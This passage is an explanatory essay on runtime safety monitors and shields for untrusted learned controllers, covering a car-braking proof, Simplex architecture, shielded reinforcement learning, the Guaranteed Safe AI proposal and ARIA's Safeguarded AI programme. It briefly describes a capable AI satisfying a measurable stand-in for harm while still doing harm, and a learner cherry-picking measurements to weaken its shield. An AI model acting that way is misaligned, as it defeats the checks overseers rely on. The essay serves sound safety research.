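Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 36 metres from the obstacle. The driver proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The car would cover 10.25 metres and then need another 27.6 to stop, which is more than 36 in total, so the monitor rejects the proposal. Holding the speed would take 10 + 25 = 35 metres, so the monitor permits it. After half a second at that speed, the obstacle is 26 metres away. Holding the speed again would take 35 metres, so the monitor brakes, and the car stops one metre short of the obstacle.

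The invariant is that the car has room to stop, or d ≥ v²/(2b). If it holds at the start of a half-second, it also holds at the end. When the monitor permits the proposal, it has just checked this inequality for the end of the half-second. When the monitor brakes instead, the car covers some distance s and slows from v to w, where v² − w² = 2bs. The stopping distance and the distance to the obstacle both shrink by s, so the invariant still holds. By induction, it holds after every half-second. Since a stopping distance is never negative, d never falls below zero, and the car never passes the obstacle.

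The proof requires no assumptions about the driver, which could be a neural network still in training or a universal program. Nobody has to prove that the driver halts, because the monitor can brake whenever a proposal doesn't arrive in time. Reading 3 is therefore false for this specification. The guarantee also holds from the first half-second, whereas BoMAI's holds only eventually.

The monitor rejects a proposal only when accepting it would leave the car unable to stop in time. Reading 4 concerns checkers that check whole programs, but this monitor checks only half a second of motion, for which a formula gives the exact answer.

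Suppose rain has halved the road's grip, so b is really 4, but the monitor still uses 8. The car brakes at 26 metres as before, but it now needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2·4·26), or about 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h). The proof is still valid, but it assumes that b is 8, which is false on the wet road.

The designers could set b to 4 permanently. The guarantee would then cover wet and dry roads, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road would have to start braking 50 metres from the obstacle, although 25 metres would be enough.

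Other drivers add more uncertainty. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) simulated two cars approaching a junction, where the monitor controlled only one of them and received delayed information about the other. The monitor allowed for the other car's worst-case behavior. With longer delays, the monitor intervened earlier and kept control longer, even when the other car did nothing dangerous.

### Simplex and shielded learning

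Engineers call this kind of design the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says it was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. The architecture combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the car, these are the learned driver, full braking and the inequality. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority to situations in which the safety assumptions hold, rather than to make the controller itself verifiable.

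Braking in a straight line has an exact formula, but for most safe controllers engineers have to work out which states the controller is certain to recover from. If they can prove recovery for only some of those states, the monitor takes over earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces these early takeovers for mobile robots that follow a path. The system uses several safe controllers and calculates the recoverable states for current conditions while the robot is moving. It stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and also when the untrusted controller had learned by imitation.

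In reinforcement learning, the monitor is usually called a shield, and it can also protect the system during training, when the learner tries actions to see what happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate shields automatically from a formal specification. These shields work with any learning algorithm, but they need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

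Feng and colleagues measured how much an imprecise model reduces performance. In one simulation, a train carries goods up and down a hill and must not overrun the end of its permitted track. The slope affects how well the train can brake, but the shield has no map of it. A fixed shield assumes the worst possible slope everywhere. An adaptive shield starts with the same assumption but refines it with noisy measurements. A measurement at one point also gives information about nearby points, because the model limits how quickly the slope can change.

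Each estimate has a small chance of being wrong, which the adaptive shield deducts from a budget fixed in advance, one in a thousand in this experiment. Once the budget runs out, the shield stops updating its estimates. Feng and colleagues prove that, if the model's assumptions hold, the train stays within its limits forever with a probability of at least 99.9 percent.

The learner may decide when to spend the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must do so without seeing their values. Otherwise it could take many measurements and keep only the most favourable one.

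After 80,000 training steps, the average results were as follows:

| Shield | Return in testing | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed shield lowered return by 2.8 points, and learning about the slope recovered 1.5 of them. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the adaptive shield lowered it by only 0.1 points, while the unshielded learner crashed 987 times in training. In another task, a robot had to find a bridge at night, and with a fixed shield it never learned to cross the river. The simulated worlds satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes follows from the theorem and doesn't show how a real train would perform.

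Shields don't always reduce performance. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents that had to cross slippery ground near lava earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent also learned to do reasonably well but kept having accidents. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a shield can lower performance when risky behaviour earns high rewards. In some of its tasks, rewards also fell temporarily after the shield changed, while the learner adapted.

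### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of assurance to advanced AI in general. A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

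In the car example, the world model is the equations of motion and the value of b, the specification is that d never falls below zero, and the proof is the induction. The AI itself can be impossible to interpret, like the learned driver.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For the world model, the grades range from having no model at all, through black-box simulators, to models that experts have fully checked or that provably follow from the laws of physics. Since nobody can write an accurate and readable model of a human, they suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. The AI has to be more cautious when the set is larger. The shield at the junction treated the other car this way, as a set of possible behaviours.

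Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent after a million steps, which is less than six days of driving in half-second steps. A wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident, so the true risk may be much lower, but the proof can't guarantee that. Their design for a self-driving car therefore has monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with a more modest specification and weaker assumptions takes over.

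### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

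The programme later cancelled its machine-learning track, shortly before applications closed. The track was to develop AI that could produce the necessary models and proofs, but Dalrymple said in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that it was cancelled because ordinary commercial models were likely to be able to do much of this soon. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the £18 million set aside for the track went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

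The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, but existing projects of that kind will run to their scheduled end. Until 1 July 2026, ARIA invited proposals to build and verify security-critical software, or to test it by attacking it. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

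Systems that combine a controller, a monitor and a backup are still possible later applications. ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress, not because of any failure in modelling the physical world. Even so, the programme has moved towards software, where specifications and models are easiest to write.

### Bodies, bridges and harm

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal proofs require complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology can't supply for real situations. Engineers had verified that the Perseverance Mars rover's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

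Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products can't cause harm. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the entire body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated that such proofs would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

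Harm can also be hard to define. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a specification against misinformation can't just require true statements. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague. Designers can replace it with something measurable, but a capable AI may find actions that satisfy the measure and still do harm.

Dickson's final objection is that a buyer would have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden fault or back door. This would require continual physical inspection, which users of an online AI service can't do.

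Advocates reply partly by choosing narrower specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of those pathogens, which doesn't require a model of the body. This answers Dickson's objection for known pathogens, but not for a new virus, which wouldn't be on the list.

Steve Omohundro, who helped write the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, addressed the physical objection in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers build reliable bridges without simulating every atom because they use tested design rules and know when the rules apply. A proof could certify that a new design follows them. A proof also doesn't always need a simulation. Conservation of energy, for example, limits how far a weight on an ideal spring can ever move. The braking proof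 likewise covers journeys of any length without simulating one. But the rules for bridges are trustworthy because people have built millions of bridges and studied the failures, and there is no comparable record for AI systems more capable than people.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out a dangerous plan reliably only if accurate models of the world are possible, and that its designers could then use such models too. But a safety proof needs a more complete model than an attacker does, because it must cover every plan the AI might try, not just one that works. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. For the car on the wet road, anyone who reads the proof can see that it depends on b.

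### A different obstacle from undecidability

These difficulties have little to do with Turing-completeness. Suppose the learned driver is a simple, completely predictable program that always proposes to hold the current speed. If the monitor has the wrong value of b, the car still hits the obstacle at 50 km/h.

A device that solved the halting problem wouldn't help either. It could determine whether a program will ever print a 7, but it couldn't measure the grip of a road. There are only finitely many DNA sequences up to any given length, so some finite table lists the harmful ones. Looking up a sequence in that table would be easy, but nobody knows what the table contains. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof avoids this difficulty by treating harm as an instruction in a program.

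Undecidability matters again when the action a monitor must judge is itself a program. A formula is enough to check half a second of motion, but if an AI agent asks to run new code on other people's computers, no monitor can always determine what that code will do. Omohundro proposes a form of Necula's proof-carrying code, in which the AI must prove that each request follows those computers' rules.

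Somebody still has to write the rules. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a remote database and triggers an unknown bug in it. The program's author can prove that the program never misuses its own memory, but to prove that it never damages the database, the author would need a specification of everything that could go wrong there, including undiscovered faults.
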